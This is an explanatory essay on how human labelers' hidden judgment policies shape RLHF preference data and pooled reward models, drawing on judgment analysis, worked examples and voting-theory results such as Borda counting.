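# Revealing hidden differences in how human labelers judge AI responses

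## Preference labels and the judgment policies behind them

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human comparisons. A labeler, usually a paid contractor, reads two or more responses to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Large sets of these labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. A preference label records which response the labeler picked, but not why. One labeler may have picked a response because it was accurate and another because it was short, and the two can't be distinguished from the data as long as both reasons favor the same response. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s when they studied how clinicians make judgments. They developed a family of methods, called judgment analysis, for working out how much weight each person gives to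 each piece of information.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the first model generates many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

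The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts produced many comparisons at modest cost. Also because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, so agreement can't be measured on them. Where OpenAI did measure agreement, labelers chose the same response about 73% of the time.

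Other developers ask for a graded answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point version that forces a choice. Developers typically reduce these grades to a win or loss before training, which erases the difference between a strong preference and a near guess. The winning response may also be incorrect, because when both responses are wrong, the labeler picks the less bad one.

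AI models now do much of the preference labeling because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. Leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though, and do not disclose their mix of human and AI labels.

The step from labels to scores relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every response a hidden score, s, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

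P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' choices likely. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the reward model gives to the response the labeler chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.11 if the model gave the chosen response 90% and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the procedure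 as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the labeler was using, on the kinds of pairs the dataset contained.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The standard formula does not include the labeler's identity. The resulting model, called a pooled reward model, is fitted as if one person had made every choice, and it merges any conflicts among the labelers into one score.

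In the last step, the reward model replaces the labelers. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes current practice, in which an optimization algorithm, typically PPO or its variant GRPO, raises the average reward of the model being trained while a penalty keeps that model's behavior close to its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well without being good. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. But it starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it also assumes that a single scale can rank every response.

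### What a labeler sees and what a labeler weighs

The lens model can describe what happens before a label exists. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised it to explain perception. People cannot observe most of what they want to know, so they combine cues into a judgment. Each cue is a piece of evidence that is somewhat informative and somewhat unreliable. In a diagram of the model, the cues fan out from the hidden fact and converge on the judgment, much as a lens gathers light.

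A cue is any feature of a response that can influence a labeler's choice, such as its length, hedging, tone, or amount of factual detail. Labelers who don't already know the answer can't see accuracy directly, so they have to infer it from things like specific dates and a confident manner. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies judgment analysis to people's ratings of AI responses, distinguishes between observable cues, the attributes a reader perceives, and the reasons the reader reports.

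The usual mathematical form is a weighted sum. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses the lens model to compare organizations with language models, writes it as

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

where J is the judgment, each C is the value of a cue, and each β is a cue weight: how far the judgment moves when that cue changes and the others stay put. The constant β₀ drops out when a labeler compares two responses, since it is the same for both.

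A person's judgment policy is the stable way they weight and combine cues. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means something unrelated, the behavior of the model in training.) In *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) define it as the consistent part of someone's judgment and trace it to the person's goals, values, training and experience. They were replying to *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that classes stable differences between judges as a form of unwanted variability. Doherty and colleagues object that these differences often reflect honest disagreement and should be examined before anyone tries to remove them. For preference data the objection seems right, at least as a starting point, because a labeler who consistently prefers cautious answers is not making an error in the way that a labeler who misclicks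 is.

A labeler's policy also depends partly on instructions. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Lambert lists as an open question how far paid labelers follow such instructions and how far they fall back on their own values.

The remaining term is the criterion, an independent right answer that a judgment can be checked against. Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, brought the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955, and Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the two student projects he drew on. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The patients had also taken an IQ test, which provided the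 criterion. Hammond fit one equation to predict the IQ scores from four inkblot cues, and a separate equation for each clinician to predict that clinician's estimates from the same cues. Comparing the equations showed that some clinicians relied on cues that carried no information, while others neglected cues that did.

*Represented but misread* (2026) applied the same comparison to language models that had to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, every model treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue barely correlated with the truth (0.03). The models ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue.

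In Hammond's other example, clinicians used psychological test results to judge how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. No objective measure of the outcome was available to serve as a criterion, so Hammond could not say who was right. He could still fit an equation to each of two clinicians, a medic and a psychologist, and compare the equations. Most preference labeling resembles the anesthesia study more than the IQ study. There is a criterion for whether a response states the boiling point of water correctly, but none for whether a correct response is too long, or too blunt for someone who has just lost a job.

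The weighted sum is a simplification, but it predicts people's judgments fairly well. Hammond's inkblot equations, fitted on half the patients, predicted the clinicians' judgments of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares human and AI annotators, cites later work that also found that linear models fit human judgments well, that more complicated terms usually add little, and that people differ substantially in their weights even when they have long experience of the task. A fitted policy can predict choices without showing that people multiply and add in their heads. Hammond later regretted relying so heavily on regression, and other researchers have since modeled some people's judgments just as well with simple rules that may use only one cue.

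### A short history, with a gap in it

In 1965 Hammond extended the lens model from one judge to two. He argued that many conflicts can be explained without selfishness or bad faith, because two people who want the same thing can disagree when they weight the evidence differently or apply their weights inconsistently. Hammond and the psychologist Berndt Brehmer tested this idea in a long series of experiments. In most of them, they trained two participants to use different cues and then asked them to reach joint judgments. Brehmer reviewed the results in 1976.

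After that, work on conflict nearly stopped. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, found 126 later publications that cited Hammond's 1965 article or Brehmer's review, but only 17 of them studied conflict with the lens model. Output peaked at three papers in 1977 and again in 1979, then fell to one or none a year. The count misses some related research on negotiation that cited neither work. Veterans of the field said that they had thought the interesting questions were settled, that the experiments took many participants and a lot of time, and that later students often lacked the statistical training. Research on group conflict moved to short questionnaires, which measure how often people say they disagree with colleagues but not what they disagree about.

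Researchers continued to study individual judges, and a 2008 meta-analysis of judgment accuracy drew on 249 studies. So the method is still sound, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI. But most of the evidence on what happens when two people with different judgment policies meet is about fifty years old.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose two labelers, Ana and Ben, judge responses by only two cues, accuracy and brevity. Ana gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, and Ben does the reverse. Both are perfectly consistent and never misread a response, get tired or change their minds.

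For any pair of responses, let x be how much more accurate the first response is than the second, and let y be how much shorter it is, both in standard deviations so that the two cues share a scale. A negative x means the first response is less accurate, and a negative y means it is longer. Ana chooses the first response whenever 0.8x + 0.2y > 0, and Ben chooses it whenever 0.2x + 0.8y > 0.

If the first response is one unit more accurate and half a unit briefer, Ana's sum is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6, so both choose it. If it is one unit more accurate and one unit wordier, Ana's sum is 0.6 and Ben's is −0.6, so Ana chooses it and Ben chooses the other. If it is one unit more accurate but only 0.2 units wordier, Ben's sum is 0.04, just enough for him to choose it too. They disagree only when one response is more accurate, the other is briefer, and the lead in brevity is between a quarter and four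 times the lead in accuracy.

How often such pairs turn up depends on how the two cues go together in the dataset. Call the correlation between the accuracy leads and the brevity leads r. Policy similarity, G, is the correlation between the judgments that two people's policies predict, which here means the correlation between Ana's sums and Ben's sums. It takes three steps to compute:

1. The covariance of the two sums is (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)r, or 0.32 + 0.68r.
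2. The variance of Ana's sums is 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8 × 0.2)r, or 0.68 + 0.32r. Ben's variance is the same, because Ben has the same two weights in the opposite order.
3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives G = (0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r).

If the leads follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a standard result then converts G into the share of pairs on which the two labelers choose the same response:

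agreement = 1 − arccos(G) / π

When the cues are uncorrelated, G is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, and Ana and Ben agree on about 66% of pairs. If we plot each pair as a point, with x across and y up, uncorrelated, normally distributed leads scatter evenly in all directions around the center. The two wedges where Ana and Ben disagree cover about 124 of the 360 degrees, or 34%, which leaves the 66% where they agree.

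If the cues correlate at 0.8, so that the more accurate response is usually the briefer one too, the cloud of points stretches along the diagonal, away from the wedges. G rises to 0.864/0.936, or 0.92, and agreement rises to about 87%, although Ana's and Ben's judgment policies have not changed.

| Correlation between the cues (r) | Policy similarity (G) | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 87% |
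| 0.26 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 66% |
| −0.8 | −0.53 | 32% |

In the bottom row, where the more accurate response is usually the longer one, Ana and Ben choose opposite responses on about two pairs in three. Such a set of pairs is plausible. A manager who saw only the first set would conclude that they were interchangeable, but one who saw only the last might suspect that one of them had misunderstood the job.

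Judgment analysts call the top row false agreement, meaning that people make the same judgments from different policies. People's behavior can contribute to it as well as arithmetic. Dhami and Olsson report that in Brehmer's experiments, pairs of participants agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though they had done less to bring their policies together. They probably did less because correlated cues let each person do well at the task while changing little.

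The 73% row deliberately matches the agreement rate of the InstructGPT labelers. A modest correlation of 0.26 is enough for two people with opposed priorities to agree that often. Two people with identical priorities could also agree at that rate if their judgments varied from day to day, so we can't tell from the rate alone which kind of labelers OpenAI had.

In a test that looks more reassuring, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. This small gap suggests that the groups had much in common. But a random split tends to put both labelers like Ana and labelers like Ben in each group, so the test may miss differences between them. The comparisons also all came from one dataset and shared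 its cue correlations.

Those correlations can change as the model is trained. Lambert notes that developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from the current version of the model they are training, or from a closely related model. An early version may ramble when it doesn't know the answer, making the shorter response more accurate, while a later version may have learned to add correct detail, making the longer one more accurate. If the cue correlation moved from 0.8 to −0.8, Ana and Ben would go from agreeing on 87% of pairs to agreeing on 32%, even if their weights stayed the same.

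## What one pooled reward model does with conflicting policies

How a pooled reward model handles conflicting policies depends on how flexible the model is and on which responses the developer puts up for comparison. Critics often say that RLHF averages disagreement away. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), for instance, describes an implicit averaging that favors majorities and neglects minorities. Averaging and neglecting minorities are different problems, because a true average would give a 40% minority 40% of the influence.

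### Half Anas and half Bens

The simplest case is a linear reward model that scores responses only by accuracy and brevity. Suppose Ana made half of the choices in the dataset and Ben made the other half. Each policy splits into a part that they share and a part on which they are opposed:

Ana: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.5(x + y) + 0.3(x − y)

Ben: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.5(x + y) − 0.3(x − y)

When the training program fits one set of weights to both labelers, it keeps the part they share. The opposed parts cancel, because whenever x − y pushes Ana toward one response, it pushes Ben equally toward the other. The pooled model therefore weights accuracy and brevity equally, though neither labeler does. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that when labelers use a 0–100 rating scale differently, the pooled fit describes an average rater who matches no actual person.

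The pooled model is a reasonable compromise. If the leads in accuracy and brevity are uncorrelated and normally distributed, it matches each labeler's choice on 83% of pairs, while Ana and Ben agree with each other on only 66%. It picks the response they both prefer when they agree, and matches one of them when they disagree. No model can match their choices more often on these data unless its input identifies the labeler.

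The conflict does, however, lower the model's confidence. If the program fitted Ana's choices alone, the weights would grow without limit, because more confident predictions always fit a perfectly consistent labeler better. On the mixture, they stop at about 2.1 each. The model then gives a response that is one unit more accurate and equally brief an 89% chance of being chosen, although Ana and Ben would both choose it every time. It gives a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer a 50% chance, although each labeler's choice would be certain. The Bradley-Terry formula can explain conflicting labels only as randomness, so the model treats the two consistent labelers as one who often makes errors.

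Equal and opposite weights cancel out when equal numbers of labelers hold them. Suppose every labeler chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula and gives accuracy a weight of 1, but half of them give a warm tone a weight of +1 and the other half −1. The pooled weight on warmth is zero, and the pooled weight on accuracy falls to about 0.84. With tone weights of +3 and −3, it falls to about 0.46. A hidden conflict over tone therefore weakens the reward model's preference for accuracy, even though all the labelers agree on accuracy. The gaps between scores also shrink, so the last step of RLHF pushes the trained model less strongly away from its starting point.

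The pooled model misleads in a different way when labelers contribute unequal numbers of choices. If Ana made three choices for every one of Ben's, the pooled weights would be in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35, and the model would match Ana on 92% of pairs and Ben on 74%. A developer who screened labelers by their agreement with the model might wrongly conclude that Ben was careless.

A common statistical remedy would make the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews methods that give each labeler a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The lower the parameter, the less the labeler's choices follow the scores and the closer they are to random. These methods can discount someone who clicks without reading, but they assume that everyone is trying to follow the same scores, so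 they would record Ben's different priorities as low reliability.

### How much a strong preference counts

For a linear model and normally distributed differences between responses, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted mean of the individual labelers' weights. Each labeler's share of that mean depends on the average variance of their choices. If a labeler would pick the first response in a pair 60% of the time, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. At 99%, it is about 0.01. The fit therefore gives a smaller share to labelers who are surer of their choices.

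As a labeler's preferences grow stronger, the discount on them grows too, and the two offset each other until the labeler's influence on the pooled model levels off. A labeler with a weight of 10 on some cue has only about 1.9 times as much influence as a labeler with a weight of 1. Aouad and colleagues conclude that this influence disappears in the limit, but that overstates their result, since Ana and Ben never waver and both still shape the pooled model.

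The ceiling can reverse a decision. In an example from the same paper, 70% of users mildly prefer one option, by one point of utility, and the other 30% strongly prefer the alternative. If the minority's preference is worth ten points, the alternative has a clearly higher average utility. But the mild supporters choose their option 73% of the time, and 70% of 73% is just over half of all choices, so the pooled model scores the majority's option higher however strongly the minority feels.

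Whether that is a defect depends on why the minority is so decisive. Some labelers may be decisive because a lot is at stake for people like them, and others because they apply a crude rule such as "shorter is better". A choice between two responses doesn't distinguish these cases.

To estimate the size of the distortion, Aouad and colleagues simulated a panel of personas calibrated to real users. The pooled weights pointed 63 degrees away from the panel's true average weights, but ordered only 12% of pairs differently than the average weights did. With uncorrelated features on a common scale, a 63-degree error would have reversed about 35% of pairs. Correlation between the features probably kept most of the error from changing the order of pairs, much as correlated cues hid the difference between Ana and Ben. A modified fitting procedure reduced the error to 41 degrees and the share of reversed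 pairs to 8%.

### Ranking by the average rate of winning

Real reward models are neural networks, which aren't limited to a few fixed weights. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the opposite extreme, a model that can give any response any score. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is invisible to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. It proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the others. Borda count is also a voting rule, so pooling labels is in effect holding an election under that rule.

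The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response that won more often must have the higher score, regardless of which opponents it beat.

Suppose that 60% of labelers rank three responses A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A.

- A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, for a total of 1.2.
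- B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for a total of 1.4.
- C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for a total of 0.4.

The pooled reward model ranks B first although 60% of labelers prefer A to B, so the complaint that pooling favors majorities is wrong in this case. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data it does so 40% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same proportions in an example where five people choose a favorite color, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. There is a case for ranking B first, since no one ranks it last, whereas 40% of labelers rank A last.

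The role of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have won 60 to 40. A still wins whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. They prove the Borda result for DPO as well, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

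Shirali and colleagues also describe "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, although long or short ones would give users a higher average reward. Medium summaries beat the others only 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for short or long ones. The team also looked for the effect in opinion surveys, including a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. Borda count favored a lukewarm answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group, while the average reward favored "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues picked this question out of many, and it involves no AI responses,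 so it shows that the effect can occur with real opinions but not how often.

Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would drop to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Most paid contractors probably have little reason to misreport, but an organized group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might do it.

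The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and unrestricted scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a linear reward model can't reproduce Borda count, so the theorem doesn't describe the model of Ana and Ben. Worse, a linear model may rank one response above another even when every labeler prefers the second. This can't happen under the conditions that Aouad and colleagues assumed, because a mean of the labelers' weights preserves any preference they all share, but it can happen with other sets of responses. Neural reward models fall somewhere between linear models and unrestricted scores.

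Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on real preference data whose hidden context they knew. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, labelers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

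| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On jailbreaks, the pooled model fell about midway between the other two. The researchers could still detect the conflict by training a variant that predicts a range of scores for each response, then calculating how much of the variation in scores the response itself explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The labelers were following different instructions and didn't necessarily hold different values, but a reward model can't distinguish the two cases from the labels.

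Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) found in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a larger reward model can pick up distinctions a small one misses but can also fit the labels worse. Suppose a third of labelers rank three responses 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 3, 1 and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. A small model that can't tell two of the responses apart has no cycle to fit. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, error from missed distinctions fell as the researchers gave the model more features, while error from irreconcilable preferences rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

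### Voting on a single item

Pooling is easy to confuse with majority voting, but the two can produce opposite results. Pooling trains the reward model on every label, including the dissenting ones. In majority voting, several people label the same pair, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice for training.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model fitted to majority-vote labels ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority, a method called the Copeland rule. In the 60/40 example, A beats both others, B beats one and C beats none.

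| Method | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all labels (average rate of winning, summed) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| Majority vote on each pair (number of majority wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

So the complaint about neglected minorities applies more to majority voting than to pooling. Voting removes the preferences of the 40% who ranked A last from the comparisons between A and the others, which makes the dataset look unanimous.

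Xiao and colleagues use a related result to defend the usual practice of paying one labeler per comparison. With a single vote on each pair, the pooled fit ranks first any response that won all of its comparisons. But each "majority" is then just one person's vote. If a randomly chosen labeler judged each pair in the example, A would win both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases would be cycles. A reward model also generalizes across prompts, so it effectively pools the votes that different people cast on similar pairs. The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to think the top-ranked response is the one the wider group of labelers would prefer.

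*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods directly, using MultiPref, in which four people labeled each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, labelers disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of these pairs that the researchers read, differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

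They then trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority-vote labels and another on all labels. On MultiPref pairs where no labeler rejected the majority's choice, the majority-vote model gave its favored response an average chance of 79%, and the all-labels model gave 67%. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 75% and 72%. This fits the shrinkage predicted by the arithmetic, in which dissent on some pairs lowers confidence on all of them, although the two training sets also differed in size. Neither model distinguished divisive pairs from the rest, since both favored one response about as firmly where labelers disagreed as where they agreed. In theory, a pooled model should predict close to 50% when labelers split evenly, so real reward models may hide disagreement even more than the theory suggests.

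Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus*, a study of Malaysian users, that one prompt can have several valid answers. Malaysia's year of independence, for example, is 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the federation that includes Sabah and Sarawak. They asked 20 participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

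Two or more responses won majority approval on 79% of prompts, but that is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would give about 80%. Similarly, 23 prompts had more than one unanimously accepted response, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The participants' written reasons do suggest that some of them valued different things, such as practical advice in one response and an explanation of the cultural background in another, but the 79% mostly reflects lenient judging. The study also didn't train a reward model. A pooled reward model scores every response and can give two equally popular ones nearly equal scores, so "discarded" describes the result of a vote better than the result of fitting a reward model. The study's more useful lesson for preference labeling is that people who have to pick one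 of two responses can't report that both are fine.

### The case for pooling

Pooling saves money because a developer can pay one labeler per comparison and train a single reward model. Shirali and colleagues, who are critical of pooling, note that separate reward models for individuals would add significant training and storage costs. A developer also may not know what kind of user is asking a question, and then one model has to serve everyone. On matters of truth or safety, a shared standard may be better than a personal one.

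Pooling also removes real noise, such as misreadings and misclicks, which mostly cancel out in a large dataset. If 100 labelers have the same policy and each makes 300 choices, the pooled weights have about a tenth of the sampling error of weights fitted to one labeler. Fitting each labeler separately loses that precision, so it makes sense only if their policies differ enough to matter.

Labelers' policies may not differ much. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labelers they hadn't been trained on almost as well as those of labelers they had, and in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, personal data improved predictions only slightly. Some of the evidence against pooling comes from simulations where researchers built in the conflict. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, assigned 60 simulated raters to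 three equal groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves proved that pooling ranks responses by their average utility if the differences between labelers follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every response. That condition fails when some responses are more divisive than others, but it may hold roughly for many everyday requests.

Theorists disagree about how much users lose on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang showed that the gap in average usefulness between an RLHF-trained model and the best possible one can grow exponentially as users' choices become more decisive. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with a more detailed analysis of a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. They found that the resulting model is nearly as useful on average as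 the best possible one if the compared responses resemble what the model produced before RLHF. If they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is another reason to collect comparisons on the current model's responses, as developers already prefer to do.

The reply by Oko and colleagues is the strongest theoretical argument for pooling, but it concerns usefulness averaged over all users. A model can score well on that measure and still give Ben long answers every day, if there are enough people like Ana. Liu and colleagues argue that the main statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate: an average, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, or a compromise that holds up across groups. A dataset of anonymous labels doesn't determine which of these to estimate, and it makes some of them impossible to estimate. Siththaranjan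 and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the average utility from such labels, however many there are.

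## Asking labelers what they value, and inferring it from their choices

The simplest way to learn why a labeler prefers one response to another is to ask. A labeler can rate the importance of accuracy, brevity and tone in a few minutes, while estimating the same priorities from choices requires many comparisons by that person. Stated weights are the cue weights or priorities that a person reports. Fitted weights are those a researcher estimates from the person's choices, as Hammond did with the clinicians' judgments. The two match only partly, so a questionnaire can't simply replace the statistics. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researcher asks and what they compare the answers with.

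### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge self-insight. In the standard test, a person judges a long series of cases described by the same cues, then divides 100 points among the cues according to how much each one mattered. The researcher fits a regression to the judgments and correlates its weights with the person's points.

In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noted "serious discrepancies" between the weights judges said they gave to cues and the weights fitted to their judgments. Newell and Shanks (2014) recount in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that judges tended to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones. In a 1972 study by Slovic and co-workers, 13 professional stockbrokers selected stocks using eight variables, and their stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34.

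Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they made it. By their account, these explanations are right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. In the best-known demonstration, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the pair's quality and never mentioned its position.

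On this theory, labelers will readily say they chose a response because it was accurate, since accuracy is an obvious reason to prefer one, but few will volunteer that they chose it for its bullet points, even if they did.

Newell and Shanks think the stocking study shows much less than its fame suggests. People usually inspect a row of items from left to right, comparing each one with the item before it. Someone who switches to the next pair whenever it seems no worse will end up with the pair on the right. If they say they chose on quality, they are describing their rule honestly, and position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the same study, likewise argues that not knowing what caused a decision process is different from not knowing the process itself.

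This objection convincingly defends the people who chose the stockings, but it helps a developer less. Suppose labelers sincerely follow the rule "pick the more informative response", and longer responses seem more informative to them. Their explanations are honest, but the reward model still learns to favor length.

Better tests have found more self-insight. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to recognize their own policy among several instead of describing it. Newell and Shanks report that people did far better at this than the usual correlations would suggest. Harries and co-workers later repeated the test with family doctors, who had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients described by 13 cues. Ten months afterwards, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the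 three that seemed closest. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. We would expect this result if about three in ten doctors knew their own policy and the rest guessed.

Some of the apparent lack of insight therefore comes from the questions. People state their weights once, at the end of a long session, while the fitted weights draw on every judgment they made. They may also report how important a cue is in general instead of how much they relied on it. Correlated cues can also make stated and fitted weights differ. A doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs may rate both as very important, but if the test cases vary them separately, the regression gives each only a moderate weight.

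When Lagnado and co-workers asked people after every judgment how much they had relied on each cue, the answers correlated strongly with the fitted weights. In another study, 19 flight instructors described their policies in structured interviews, and for 12 of them these descriptions predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a self-insight test compares two reconstructions of a policy, one by a statistical procedure and one by the judge. We can't tell from a mismatch alone which reconstruction is wrong.

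### How much an inaccurate answer costs

Weights fitted to people's judgments usually predict their new judgments better than the weights they state. This was true in nearly every case that Reilly and Doherty examined. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) also found that regression reproduced judgments best, but for people whose stated policy was essentially a weighted sum, the stated and fitted weights led to very similar predictions.

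Ana's case shows why. Her true weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity. Suppose she makes the usual mistake and reports 0.6 and 0.4, understating the major cue and overstating the minor one. The formula that gave the agreement between Ana and Ben also gives the agreement between Ana's real choices and the choices her stated weights predict:

| Correlation between the cues | Ana's choices predicted correctly |
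|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% |
| 0 | 89% |
| −0.8 | 83% |

A developer who only wants to know whether Ana cares more about accuracy than brevity would get the right answer by asking her. The larger risk is that the questionnaire leaves out a cue that affects her choices, because then her answers can't reveal it, however well she knows herself.

### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

The PRISM dataset allows a direct test with AI responses. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from paid crowdworkers. Participants first used 0–100 sliders to rate the importance of eight attributes, such as being "factual and informative" or safe. They then had up to seven conversations, each about a topic of their choice, their values, or a controversial subject. Up to four AI models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each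 conversation, participants rated their top-rated answer on most of the same attributes, reported how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and could comment in their own words.

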